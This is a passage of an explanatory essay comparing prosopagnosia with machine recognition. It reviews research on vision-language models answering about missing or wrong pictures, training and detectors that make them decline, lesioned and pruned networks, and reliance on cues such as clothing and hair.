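| Blank | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Different kind | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong picture of the right kind | 37.5% | 24.4% |

The model nearly always recognised a blank, but it still accepted about a quarter of the wrong pictures of the right kind. As a side effect, it refused more questions whose picture was correct. These false refusals rose from 2.6% to 14.8% on average, and ranged from 3.5% to 25% between runs that differed only in their random starting point. The worst case was a second run of another model, InternVL3-8B, in which mirages fell to 3% but the model refused 44% of the correct pictures.

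A separate experiment varied the training examples to find out which ones mattered:

| Pictures used in training | Mirages, blank | Mirages, wrong picture of the right kind | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 72% | 37% | 2% |
| Correct only | 100% | 94% | 0% |
| Correct and blank | 0% | 92% | 0% |
| Correct and both kinds of wrong picture | 22% | 15% | 26% |
| All four | 0% | 17% | 22% |

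Further training on correct pictures alone made the model accept almost anything. Training on blanks helped it detect blanks but little else. Training it to refuse unanswerable questions about correct pictures did not help much, as it still produced mirages for 77% of the unsuitable pictures. A model seems to learn to detect the particular kinds of loss it was trained on, much as the voice-and-face systems described earlier coped without a face only if their training had included missing faces.

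The effect of the training carried over partly to new material. When Ahmed and colleagues left one of ten subject areas out of the training, the average mirage rate in the omitted areas was 9.0%, close to the 8.5% after training on all ten. On MMStar, a separate set of questions, the rate fell from 38% to 5% with almost no change in accuracy. An automatic judge identified the mirages, and comparison with human labels suggests that it overestimates the rates both before and after training.

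### Checking from outside

Another remedy leaves the model alone and adds a check before its answer reaches the user. Miah and colleagues use CLIP, the network trained to match images with text. It divides the picture into patches and processes them in successive layers. At each layer, their detector finds the ten patches that best match the question and averages their similarity to it. If the picture is suitable, this similarity should build up in the later layers as the network picks out the relevant object. The detector combines four measurements:

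score = 0.50 × final + 0.25 × late + 0.15 × gain + 0.10 × slope.

"Final" is the similarity between the question and the whole picture, "late" is the average patch similarity in the later half of the layers, "gain" is how much "late" exceeds the average in the earlier half, and "slope" is the overall trend. If the score is too low, the system declines to answer.

This detector alone reduced the share of unsuitable pictures that were wrongly accepted to 10%. Adding a test for blank images, the model's own classification of the picture and a few other signals brought the share to 8–10%, depending on the model. The whole check added about 6% to the time taken.

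Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of the problem inside two open models while a picture was present. They used a probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal numbers as input, to distinguish cases in which the model gave nearly the same answer with and without the picture from cases in which, without the picture, it responded that it could not answer. On three sets of questions combined, the basic probe was right 72% of the time for one model and 61% for the other. A classifier that used only the text of the responses was right 65% and 52% of the time.

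A probe that compared the internal numbers with and without the picture did better, at 92% and 77%. This result is less impressive because the researchers had also defined the two groups by comparing responses with and without the picture.

Ben-Levi and colleagues also suggest there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model works out the answer from the text without using visual information. In the other, it forms something like a false internal picture and answers from that. Rewriting the questions might prevent the first kind but not the second. The evidence is indirect, and they present the distinction as a hypothesis.

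Ahmed and colleagues compared training and outside checks on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The detector in the table is a different one that uses SigLIP, an image-and-text network. The probe is also not Ben-Levi and colleagues' own.

| Method | Mirages | False refusals | Correct answers when the picture was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 2% | 55% |
| Training to decline | 6% | 29% | 45% |
| Separate detector | 6% | 26% | 38% |
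| Probe of internal states | 5% | 38% | 40% |

All three methods removed most mirages but also led to refusals on many good pictures. Training preserved the most correct answers, perhaps because it can improve the model's answers, while a detector can only discard them. Simple instructions gave a worse trade-off. Telling the model to decline when it should produced 7% mirages and 38% false refusals, and making it judge the picture first produced under 1% mirages and 71% false refusals.

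### A hidden face instead of a missing picture

None of these experiments asked a model to identify a person whose face was hidden. They removed or replaced the whole picture. Blurring only the face would leave the coat, hair and surroundings in view. Ahmed and colleagues did blur correct pictures, and the trained model's refusal rate rose from 29% to 63% as the blur increased. A model can therefore learn to respond to a loss of detail as well as to a blank, but it's unclear whether it would respond if only the face were blurred.

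Most of the trained models' remaining mirages occurred when they were given a wrong picture of the right kind. They were most common with chest X-rays, which look much alike. This weakness matters a great deal for recognition, because a picture of the wrong person is also a wrong picture of the right kind. Two people in similar dark clothes on a surveillance camera may be as hard to tell apart as two chest X-rays.

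Expectation could make this worse. The question "Is this Ben?" supplies a name, and a model that fills in missing details with whatever usually goes with such a question might accept anyone in a coat like Ben's as Ben. People with prosopagnosia can make the same mistake when they are expecting someone.

Re-identification models and face recognisers need a different remedy because they return similarity scores instead of sentences. They can withhold a match only if engineers set a threshold or add a quality measure, like the confidence scores in the system that combines face, voice and motion.

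The housemate test described earlier could directly measure whether a model notices that the face is missing. Experimenters would blur the face in some pictures, swap the coat in others, and allow "I can't tell" as an answer. They would need to count unnecessary refusals as well as wrong identifications, because a model that had learned to decline whenever it couldn't see a face would ignore other useful cues. Many people with prosopagnosia, for example, can identify a friend by voice or walk.

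It would be better for the model to give its best guess and the reason for it, such as "probably Ben, going by the coat". It still couldn't tell from that picture whether Ben had lent his coat to someone else. But the user would know that the guess was not based on the face, and could look for another clue or ask.

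## What happens when the damage is inside the network?

Hiding a face from a recognition model leaves the model itself intact. To imitate brain damage, researchers switch off part of a trained network, a procedure called lesioning or ablation, and then give it clear pictures.

Researchers have damaged neural networks in experiments since the 1990s, usually to learn how the brain might divide its work. Most of these experiments measure how much accuracy the network loses, and very few test which cues it uses afterwards.

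### Two experts and a gate

In *A Mixture of Experts Model Exhibiting Prosopagnosia*, Dailey, Cottrell and Padgett (1997) asked how a brain could develop a separate system for faces. One reason to think such a system exists was WJ, a man with severe prosopagnosia who acquired a flock of sheep and learned to tell them apart. When tested on sheep he had never seen, he did better than with human faces, while other people did better with human faces.

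The model consisted of two small networks, the "experts", and a third network, the "gate", which set how much each expert counted. For each picture, the output was

O = g₁O₁ + g₂O₂,

where O₁ and O₂ are the experts' answers and the weights g₁ and g₂ add up to 1. The task was to name 12 people from their faces and to sort 36 objects into cups, books and drinks cans. During training, the expert that did better on a picture received more of the correction from it, and the gate learned to favour that expert for similar pictures. One expert came to dominate on faces and the other on objects.

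Dailey and colleagues then removed connections at random from one expert at a time. As the damage to the face expert increased, face recognition fell steeply and object recognition fell slowly. Once the face expert contributed nothing, the object expert got 19% of the faces right. When the object expert contributed nothing instead, the face expert still got 62% of the objects right.

But the tasks were not equally hard. Guessing would be right 8% of the time among 12 people and 33% of the time among three kinds of object. After correcting for chance, the object expert kept about 12% of the network's ability with faces, and the face expert kept about 43% of the network's ability with objects. The difference is still large, but Dailey and colleagues suspected that it arose because only the faces required fine distinctions, and they had not yet run the control experiment. They had also tried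 270 combinations of training settings to find the one that divided the pictures most sharply between the experts, so the experiment shows that a network can develop a face specialist, but not that networks usually do.

The gate sets each expert's weight from the picture alone, so damage to one expert does not change the weights or give the healthy expert more influence. If the gate gives the face expert a weight of 0.9 for a certain face, the weight is still 0.9 after that expert loses half its connections.

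Something similar may happen in people. Dailey and colleagues discuss LH, a man with prosopagnosia who recognised upside-down faces as well as other people did but was worse with upright ones. One explanation is that upright faces still go to the damaged system. DS, the stroke patient described earlier, was also worse with upright faces than with upside-down ones.

The object expert recognised 19% of the faces, possibly from secondary cues such as a beard or a hairline. The experiment did not include altered pictures to test this.

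### Switching off the face units

Later networks specialised without being built with separate experts or a gate. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, found that networks trained only on faces or only on objects did poorly at recognising the other. Networks trained on both tasks developed largely separate systems for faces and objects.

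Miao and Dobs (2025), in *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization*, damaged one of these networks, which could recognize 1,714 people and 423 kinds of object. In its last convolutional layer, they identified the 20% of filters whose removal most harmed face recognition, and did the same for object recognition. Switching off the face filters cut face accuracy from 92.5% to 30.5%, and switching off the object filters cut object accuracy from 52.3% to 21.2%.

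These losses are large partly because the experimenters picked the filters whose removal did the most damage. Removing an equal number at random would show how much of the loss any lesion of that size causes. The damaged network still did far better than guessing, which would be right less than 0.1% of the time among 1,714 people.

Researchers remove units in groups because removing just one can be misleading. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), removing one unit that responded to beds made the network much worse at recognizing bed-related pictures but hardly changed its overall accuracy. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that several units may do the same job, so removing one may have little effect even if the job is important.

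AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) report the experiment with the best controls in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*. They started with Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that accepts pictures, sound and text, and assigned each unit a position on an imaginary sheet. Further training encouraged neighbouring units to respond alike, so units that responded most strongly to faces formed clusters, as face-selective neurons do in the brain. They located these clusters using videos that neuroscientists use to find face areas in people.

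Suppressing the 10% of units in the visual part of the model that were most selective for faces reduced its accuracy on faces almost to zero but hardly changed its accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects. Suppressing the clusters for bodies, scenes or objects left its accuracy on faces nearly intact. Boosting 15% of the face units made the model detect a face in almost every picture, whatever it showed.

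This result is very clean, but the deficit is not prosopagnosia. The paper calls the task face identification, but it appears to have involved sorting pictures into categories, so the right answer was "face" and not a person's name. PS, the kindergarten teacher with acquired prosopagnosia, can recognize that a picture shows a face even when she sees it only briefly, so the damaged model had lost an ability that she still has.

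### Damage followed by retraining

Miao and Dobs also retrained their damaged network. In some runs they switched units off only at the start, so training could bring them back into use. In others they kept the units off throughout.

| Units switched off | How long | Retrained on | Face accuracy | Object accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | At the start only | Faces | Recovered | Fell |
| Face | At the start only | Faces and objects | Recovered | No decline |
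| Face | Throughout | Faces and objects | Recovered | No decline |
| Face and object | Throughout | Faces and objects | Recovered | Recovered |

Face accuracy returned to its original level or higher in every case, even when the face units never worked again. The only lasting loss was in object recognition, which occurred when retraining didn't include objects.

To find out which units supported the recovered abilities, Miao and Dobs switched off the original units again after retraining. When the object units had been free to recover, switching them off again did about as much harm as the first time, so the network had gone back to using them. It had also gone back to using the face units, more so after retraining on both tasks than on faces alone.

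When the face units stayed off, other units must have taken over face recognition. Miao and Dobs infer that these were not the object units, because the object units were still about as important for recognizing objects as before. This evidence is indirect, since a unit could help recognize faces and still matter for objects. A more direct test would be to switch off the object units and measure face recognition. Miao and Dobs did not locate the units that took over, and they say they cannot tell whether a new group of units had come to specialize in faces or face recognition had spread across the network.

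The damage was limited to one layer, which probably made recovery easier. All the earlier layers still worked, so the network may only have needed a new route from them to the right name.

The lasting effect of damage to a network depends on whether it can still learn. A frozen model, whose connections no longer change, would stay at 30% accuracy on pictures of faces however many it processed. With further training, the same model gets back above 90%. PS fits neither case. She has kept learning since her accident, but decades of seeing faces, often while hearing a voice that identified the person, have not restored her face recognition. She learned to use other cues instead. Miao and Dobs point out that the brain's capacity to reorganise may decline as it develops.

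A frozen model could still fall back on other cues. Work on the Hydra effect showed that disabling one layer can change how much a later layer contributes, without any change to the connections. A damaged recogniser might therefore rely more on hair straight away.

Nor does a recovered score guarantee that a network uses the same cues as before. Pictures of faces usually include some hair, and a retrained network that had come to rely on it more could still do well on ordinary photographs. Miao and Dobs did not test this. An experimenter could do so with the hair-swapping test described earlier, using four versions of the network:

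- the original network
- the damaged network, frozen
- the damaged network after retraining
- the original network after the same amount of extra training

Suppose the swap lowers the original network's performance by 1 unit. If it lowers the damaged, frozen network's performance by 2 units, the damaged network is falling back on hair. If the drop is 1 unit in the frozen network and 2 in the retrained one, the damaged network learned to rely more on hair during retraining. Testing the undamaged network after extra training would show whether the damage contributed to that change.

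The experimenter would also have to damage more than one layer. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that no single layer is responsible for a shortcut. Earlier layers generally helped the network pick up the spurious cue, and later layers lost information about the real cue. Damage near the end of a network might therefore remove much of what it has learned about faces but leave a simple cue such as hair colour untouched.

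### Patient PS and the layers of a network

Faghel-Soubeyrand and colleagues did the opposite, comparing a damaged brain with undamaged networks. The brain was that of PS, a woman who was hit by the wing mirror of a London bus, which injured two areas important for faces, one on each side of the brain. The researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalps of PS and 18 other people during roughly 3,200 presentations of 49 pictures. Participants had to press a key whenever a picture appeared twice in a row.

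The 49 pictures make 1,176 pairs (49 × 48 ÷ 2). For every 4 milliseconds of the recordings, the researchers measured how well a simple classifier could use brain activity to tell the two pictures in each pair apart. They made a similar list of 1,176 differences for each layer of a network, then correlated the layers' lists with the brain's. A high correlation means that pairs of pictures that produce very different brain activity also tend to produce very different responses in the layer.

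Between about 72 and 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared, PS's brain activity matched the network's early layers better than other people's did. From about 300 milliseconds, it matched the sixth and seventh of the eight layers less well than theirs did. Her late activity was also unusually similar to her own early activity, mainly for pairs that included a face. This would make sense if the later stages of her visual system transformed the output of the early stages less than usual.

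The weaker match with late layers is the more reliable finding because it also appeared with two other networks, one trained on faces and one on objects. The stronger match with early layers appeared only with a network trained on ecoset, a broad set of images chosen to resemble what people see in daily life.

The researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons. They made about 1,600, from about 200 time points for each of eight layers, so about 80 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The early effect covers only about two dozen comparisons, while the late one covers more than a hundred. The calculation is rough because neighbouring time points tend to give similar results, but it is another reason to trust the late effect more.

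Even a strong resemblance would not show that PS and the network share a strategy. The network's early layers respond to simple features such as edges. If PS's brain reacts strongly to the same features, the two lists will correlate whether or not she uses those features to identify people, which nobody in the experiment had to do.

Earlier experiments that revealed only parts of each face give better evidence about PS's strategy than the EEG study, which did not vary any cues. In those experiments, she relied on the mouth and the outer contours, while other people rely mostly on the eyes.

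A resemblance between a damaged model's errors and a patient's can be misleading. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) compares the errors language models make when different components are damaged with those of people with aphasia, a loss of language usually caused by brain damage. The best match, with a cosine similarity of 0.81, was between damage to the "keys", part of the mechanism that selects which earlier words to use, and anomic aphasia, a difficulty in finding words. But the same damage also scored 0.70 against the human control group, and the paper warns that such similarities do not show that a component implements a human syndrome.

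The same caution applies to *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025), which updated the two-expert experiment by damaging experts within a language model. Widespread damage produced errors like those of Broca's aphasia, which mainly affects speech production, and more local damage produced errors like those of Wernicke's aphasia, which mainly affects comprehension.

### How well do face networks model human face perception?

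We can learn about prosopagnosia from a lesion in a network only if the intact network works somewhat like an ordinary viewer. In the 2021 preprint *Not so fast*, Guo, Ma and colleagues tested this with 707 short videos of unfamiliar faces. They scanned the brains of people watching the videos and compared the responses with those of three face recognition networks, using the same kind of list of differences.

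Correlations between the networks were above 0.7 in their middle layers, and brain responses were also consistent from person to person. But correlations between networks and brains were below 0.1, and the networks explained at most 3% of the variation in brain responses. The final layer, which produces the embedding, matched the brain much less closely than the middle layers did.

Guo and colleagues conclude that these networks have "limited validity" as models of how people process faces in natural settings. They attribute the mismatch partly to movement and to what viewers infer about a person, neither of which the networks represent. However, people's judgements of which faces looked alike agreed well with the networks' middle layers but poorly with the brain responses. A network could therefore be a reasonable model of some decisions about faces even if it is a poor model of the brain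 activity behind them.

Behavioural evidence is more favourable. Van Dyck and Gruber (2022), in *Modeling biological face recognition with deep convolutional neural networks*, review studies in which networks trained to identify people had trouble with upside-down faces, were better at recognising faces from the ethnic groups they had trained on, and relied on the same features as people, such as eye shape and eyebrow thickness. Networks trained only on objects generally did not show these effects. Dobs, Yuan and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks*. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, found that networks trained on both faces and objects came closer to the human tendency to see faces in things like electrical sockets.

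Critics quoted in the review say that such networks account for "almost no results from psychological research". That claim now looks too strong. But two systems can make the same mistakes for different reasons, and these comparisons cover only features within the face. They do not show that a network uses hair, clothing or gait as a person does, and they are even weaker evidence about a damaged network.

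### Does compression increase reliance on spurious cues?

Engineers also damage networks on purpose to make them smaller and so that they need less computing power to run. In pruning, they set many connections to zero, often with little effect on overall accuracy.

Average accuracy can hide uneven losses. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) found that pruning did the most harm on pictures that people also find hard to classify, and that it made networks more sensitive to corrupted images. A review, *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), reports that pruning networks trained on celebrity faces increased errors for under-represented groups.

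Moderate pruning may be harmless. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh, 2023) showed that some networks with fewer than 10% of their connections left were as accurate as the originals and not much more biased. When even more connections were removed, the outputs became less certain and more strongly correlated, and bias increased. The networks might have begun to infer one trait from another that usually goes with it, which would be reliance on a spurious cue.

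Pruning can also reduce reliance on shortcuts if engineers remove the right connections. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, lists pruning among the remedies. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) tested such a method on networks that had to name a celebrity's hair colour, with gender as the misleading cue. It measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of hair colour and gender that the network handled worst. The best results came from removing 40–50% of the connections. Removing more than 70% lowered accuracy for every group.

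In *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*, Zawish and Davy (2026) compared several compression methods on eight image datasets used to study spurious cues, including UrbanCars. These methods discard half of the patches into which CLIP divides each picture. This saves computing time but leaves the network's connections intact, so it is closer to hiding part of the picture than to brain damage.

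| Method | Average change in worst-group accuracy | Datasets where it fell |
|---|---|---|
| FastV | +2.3% | 2 of 8 |
| FiCoCo | +2.3% | 4 of 8 |
| EViT | −4.3% | 4 of 8 |
| PatchRank | −5.2% | 4 of 8 |
| PACT | −7.1% | 5 of 8 |
| Text-guided pruning | −36.7% | 7 of 8 |

Text-guided pruning keeps the image patches that best match a description such as "a photo of a bird". In pictures of waterbirds, the patches showing water matched the description better than those showing the bird, so the method tends to discard the bird and keep the background. This leaves the model with little but the spurious cue.

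Removing the background instead does not always help. When Zawish and Davy blacked out what a program identified as background before discarding patches, worst-group accuracy rose by 82.5% on UrbanCars but fell by 70% on another collection, ImageNet-9. They could predict the direction of the change for seven of the eight collections by checking whether background patches matched the text better than the object did. One of those seven was a tie at zero accuracy.

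As in the earlier UrbanCars experiments, a fall in accuracy does not prove that the spurious cue has gained weight. Suppose a car adds 4 units of log-odds to the right answer, and the background adds or subtracts 2. Compression then halves the evidence from the car and leaves the background's weight unchanged:

| | Usual background | Misleading background |
|---|---|---|
| Before compression | +6 (99.8%) | +2 (88%) |
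| After compression | +4 (98%) | 0 (50%) |

Accuracy with a misleading background drops from 88% to 50%, but changing the background makes a 4-unit difference in both rows. This is standing reliance, which the evidence from the car had mostly hidden. The crossed test described earlier could distinguish it from fallback. UrbanCars already contains every combination of car and background, so researchers could run that test before and after pruning the connections without making new pictures.

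## Does it matter that a model does not tire?

For people with prosopagnosia, recognising others takes attention and is tiring, and this affects which meetings they prepare for and which they avoid. A model does not tire, though its computing power costs money, which is why engineers compress networks. A model may therefore not use secondary cues in the same way as people with prosopagnosia, even when it makes the same mistakes.

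### The effort of recognising people

Adams, Hills and colleagues (2019), in *Coping Strategies for Developmental Prosopagnosia*, asked 50 adults with lifelong prosopagnosia how they cope, and also asked 26 people close to them and three parents of children with the condition. Many of the adults said their strategies were mentally exhausting. Some write long notes about a person and study them alongside a photograph before a meeting. Partners and relatives were often unaware of much of this work, perhaps because the adults did it so well.

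The survey by Lowes and colleagues suggests that people ration this effort. Several participants review their notes when they expect to see someone. Others keep a small circle of friends, in one case because learning to recognise a new one takes "monumental effort". One participant asks their husband to wait in a particular spot while they use an airport toilet, so that they don't have to search a crowd for him afterwards.

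Strategies can also fail when something else takes up a person's attention. One participant may not recognise someone they met earlier the same day if the participant was busy at the time, especially with complicated work. Another thought they had relied too much on the name labels in online meetings and paid even less attention to what people looked like. Gradient starvation has a similar effect on a network.

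Not everyone with face blindness finds it such hard work. Adams and colleagues found that some people use no strategies, and one survey participant did not realise they used any until they read the researchers' list. Long practice may make some strategies nearly automatic.

### What response times show

Response times give a rough measure of effort that does not depend on people's own accounts. Stollhoff and colleagues found that people with congenital prosopagnosia could match faces normally if they took longer. They also subtracted from each person's response time the viewing time that person needed to get 80% right. This removed the difference between people with and without prosopagnosia, which suggests that those with the condition look at a face for longer but take no longer to decide.

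When experimenters showed a new face for between 50 and 750 milliseconds, people with prosopagnosia recognised it less accurately than others at every duration and gained slightly less from longer viewing. Effort spent finding a distinctive feature can also be wasted. One woman learned a face by a small mole on the left of the neck. She recognised the person whenever the head was turned to the left, but not when it was turned to the right, which hid the mole.

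*Face Feature Change Detection Ability in Developmental Prosopagnosia and Super-Recognisers* (2024) also found that people with prosopagnosia were as accurate as others at noticing changes to a face, but slower. They may have been checking the features one by one.

In *Evidence for different visual processing strategy for non-face stimuli in developmental prosopagnosia*, Lowes, Hancock and Bobak (2024) gave 21 people who reported lifelong prosopagnosia and 90 others a set of puzzles without faces. Participants had eight minutes to solve as many as they could, choosing which of four abstract shapes completed each pattern.

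| | Prosopagnosia | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles attempted | 35.2 | 45.2 |
| Puzzles solved | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| Share of attempts correct | 68% | 57% |
| Typical time for a correct answer | 11.2 seconds | 8.4 seconds |

The people with prosopagnosia took about a third longer over each correct answer and were, if anything, more accurate. They were also slower, but no less accurate, in a memory test with bicycles. Their slowness with faces may therefore be partly a general habit of caution. Perhaps years of checking before they greet anyone have made them careful, though the experiment did not test this.

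Caution does not fully explain the extra time. With puzzles and bicycles, taking longer came with slightly higher accuracy, so the groups did equally well once the researchers adjusted accuracy for speed. With faces, the same adjustment made the difficulties clearer, raising the share of people with suspected prosopagnosia who met the criteria from 58% to 83%. On the Cambridge Face Memory Test, the most accurate people in the comparison group were also faster, whereas the more accurate people with prosopagnosia were slower, which suggests that they need the time to answer correctly.

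A direct test of effort would give people a second task, such as counting tones, while they tried to recognise faces. *Measuring the Contributions of Perceptual and Attentional Processes* (2023) argues that recognising a face from its features takes mental resources, so it should suffer when attention is divided. If so, a second task should impair recognition more in people with prosopagnosia than in others. Nobody appears to have run this experiment with them, so the evidence that their strategies fail when they are distracted comes from their own reports.

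### Effort or worry?

Some of the exhaustion comes from worry. More than two thirds of the survey's participants feared that others would misinterpret their failures, for example as rudeness. For many, the pressure to recognise people they were supposed to know was worse than the mental work. One participant described being both exhausted by trying so hard and very worried.

Effort and worry can also lead to the same behaviour. Some participants limited their circle of friends because learning to recognise a new person took so much effort, and others because they would then know fewer people they might embarrass themselves by not recognising. Name labels in online meetings remove both problems, so people's liking for them does not show which mattered more.

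Studies of the general population suggest that poor face recognition and anxiety are largely separate. Davis, McKone and colleagues (2011), in *Individual Differences in the Ability to Recognise Facial Identity*, tested 137 people and found that those with poorer face recognition were slightly more socially anxious. The correlation was about −0.18, so face recognition accounted for about 3% of the variation in anxiety. *Detecting Superior Face Recognition Skills in a Large Sample* (2016) found practically no correlation (0.01) in 251 young British adults. Neither study selected people with prosopagnosia, whose failures to recognise people are much more frequent and embarrassing.

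Response times separate the two a little better, because someone taking a test alone at a computer has nobody to offend. An experimenter could also vary each one separately, using the counting task to take up attention and an observer to create social pressure.

### The same computation for every cue

A standard recogniser does the same amount of work on every picture, so it does not have to choose which cues are worth the effort. The face recognition system that da Hora describes always turns 12,544 pixels into 512 numbers, using the same calculations whether the picture shows a clear face, a scarf or a black rectangle. Comparing those numbers with one stored face takes 512 multiplications, so a search through 10,000 people takes 5.12 million, whether the eyes or the hair contributed most to the match.

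The amount of computation required therefore can't explain why such a model relies on a weak cue. The model learned to do so in training, where clothing or hair may have been an easy way to get the right answer. The amount of computation also doesn't explain when the model stops using the cue. Someone with prosopagnosia may check a person's hair, then wait for them to speak, and can give up at any point. The recogniser processes the whole picture in the same way however many searches it has already run, and a threshold then determines whether it returns a match.

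### Computation as a budget

One reply is that models still use computation, and engineers design systems to save it. *VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification* (Dominguez-Dager, Cazorla and Lepetit, 2026) describes one such system, which uses two re-identification models, DIFFER and SapiensID. If both rank the same person first, the system returns SapiensID's ranking. Otherwise, it merges their shortlists and uses a vision-language model, Qwen3.6-27B, to rank the candidates.

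The researchers tested the system on recordings of 22 people, made over seven months by seven cameras in an office. The people changed clothes between sessions. The better of the two models, SapiensID, had an average rank-1 accuracy of 51.4%. Adding the vision-language model as a judge raised this to 64.4%, while the best simple way of combining the two models' scores reached 55.0%. Although 22 people is a small sample, the improvement over SapiensID was statistically significant in all four tests that make up the average.

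The judge accounts for more than 99% of the system's computation. Calling it only when the two models disagreed cut the number of calls by 40% and computation by about 35%. The table shows the results for different maximum numbers of candidates, with computation for the full set of tests in quadrillions of operations.

| Maximum candidates | Rank-1, judge called on disagreement | Computation | Rank-1, judge always called | Computation |
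|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 62.1% | 594 | 63.1% | 905 |
| 16 | 64.4% | 921 | 65.0% | 1,409 |
| 40 | 63.9% | 1,694 | 63.8% | 2,594 |

Calling the judge less often did not significantly change rank-1 accuracy, but it lowered mAP by 1.8 to 3.8 points. Allowing 40 candidates instead of 16 nearly doubled the computation without improving rank-1 accuracy.

The designers set this limit on computation, though it resembles a person saving effort for difficult cases or asking a partner for help only when unsure. The rule that saves computation just compares the two models' top results before the judge receives anything. The judge gets the same instructions however many searches it has already handled, and no information about how much computation is left. If electricity became free, the designers could delete the rule and call the judge every time, and the judge would handle each search as it does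 now.

The designers also decided when the judge should use a weak cue. They told it to go by features such as build and apparent age, and to consider "fashion style" only if it is unsure. The survey participant who puts clothing near the bottom of her list does much the same, but she learned to do so from experience. The instruction may not matter much. Removing the permission to consider style lowered rank-1 accuracy by 1.7 points in one of the tests, which could be due to chance.

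Long lists do cause something like overload in the judge. With up to six candidates, it almost always produced a valid ranking at the first attempt. With up to 40, it needed correcting in as many as 22% of the cases it received in one test. Longer lists also made it more likely to move the right person down the ranking. People with prosopagnosia have trouble with crowds too, but they can also become worn out over an evening. The judge's difficulty depends only on the current list, so a long list would not make the next one harder.

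Even with more computation, the judge made errors because of misleading cues. In one search, it treated long hair as a sign that someone was a woman and moved three correct pictures from near the top of the list to ninth place or below.

Engineers could train a model to limit how long it examines each case, for instance by deducting a small penalty from its training reward for every word it writes. The model might then learn to examine easy cases briefly and difficult ones at length. That would be closer to how people ration effort, but the engineers would still have chosen the penalty, and nothing would build up from one search to the next as tiredness does.

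### Could a threshold do the same job?

The model's lack of effort mainly weakens the comparison of when people look for secondary cues and how hard they look. It matters less for comparing mistakes, because a coat can lead both a person and a model to the wrong answer, however much effort it took to use.

Effort isn't a good safeguard against weak cues, because some of them are the easiest to use. The participant who ranks clothing so low still tries to memorise what people are wearing when she meets them at a party. That makes sense for one evening, when nobody is likely to change clothes, but it shows that a lack of time can lead someone to use a less lasting cue.

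A simple calculation separates the job that effort does from the job a threshold could do. Suppose that greeting a friend is worth 1, greeting a stranger by mistake costs 4, and saying nothing is worth 0. If the chance that the person is a friend is p, greeting them is worth

p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4,

which is positive only when p is above 80%. Someone who is 60% sure, going by a coat, should say nothing yet.

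They could also walk over and listen to the person's voice, which we'll suppose would settle the question. There is a 60% chance of finding a friend, so listening is worth 0.6 minus the effort. Early in the evening the effort might be 0.2, so listening is worthwhile. After three hours it might be 0.8, so they stay where they are. The 80% threshold is the same both times, so tiredness has changed only whether they look for more evidence.

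A recogniser with an 80% threshold would also withhold the match at 60%, so a threshold can do the same job as a person's caution here, and more consistently. But it can't replace the decision to go and listen, because a standard recogniser has already used everything in the picture. Someone would have to add a further step, such as calling the judge or asking a human operator, and decide when that step was worth taking.

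The system with the judge always returns a ranking, but its published results show roughly what would happen if it declined to answer whenever the two models disagreed:

| Rule | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| SapiensID always answers | 51.4% | 48.6% | 0% |
| Judge settles disagreements | 64.4% | 35.6% | 0% |
| System declines when the models disagree | 30.4% | 9.2% | 60.4% |

Declining to answer would prevent most of the mistakes but also lose many correct answers, as happened when researchers trained vision-language models to decline. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the use, since a wrong match could be disastrous in a police search but hardly matters in a photo album.

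Agreement between the models was also a more reliable sign of a correct match in some tests than in others. When the models agreed, they were right 86% of the time if several cameras had filmed people within one session, but only 64% and 71% of the time in two tests with recordings from different days. One possible reason is that both models still respond to clothing and can agree on the wrong person because of a similar coat. A threshold on similarity scores would have the same weakness, so engineers should set it using searches in which people have changed their clothes.
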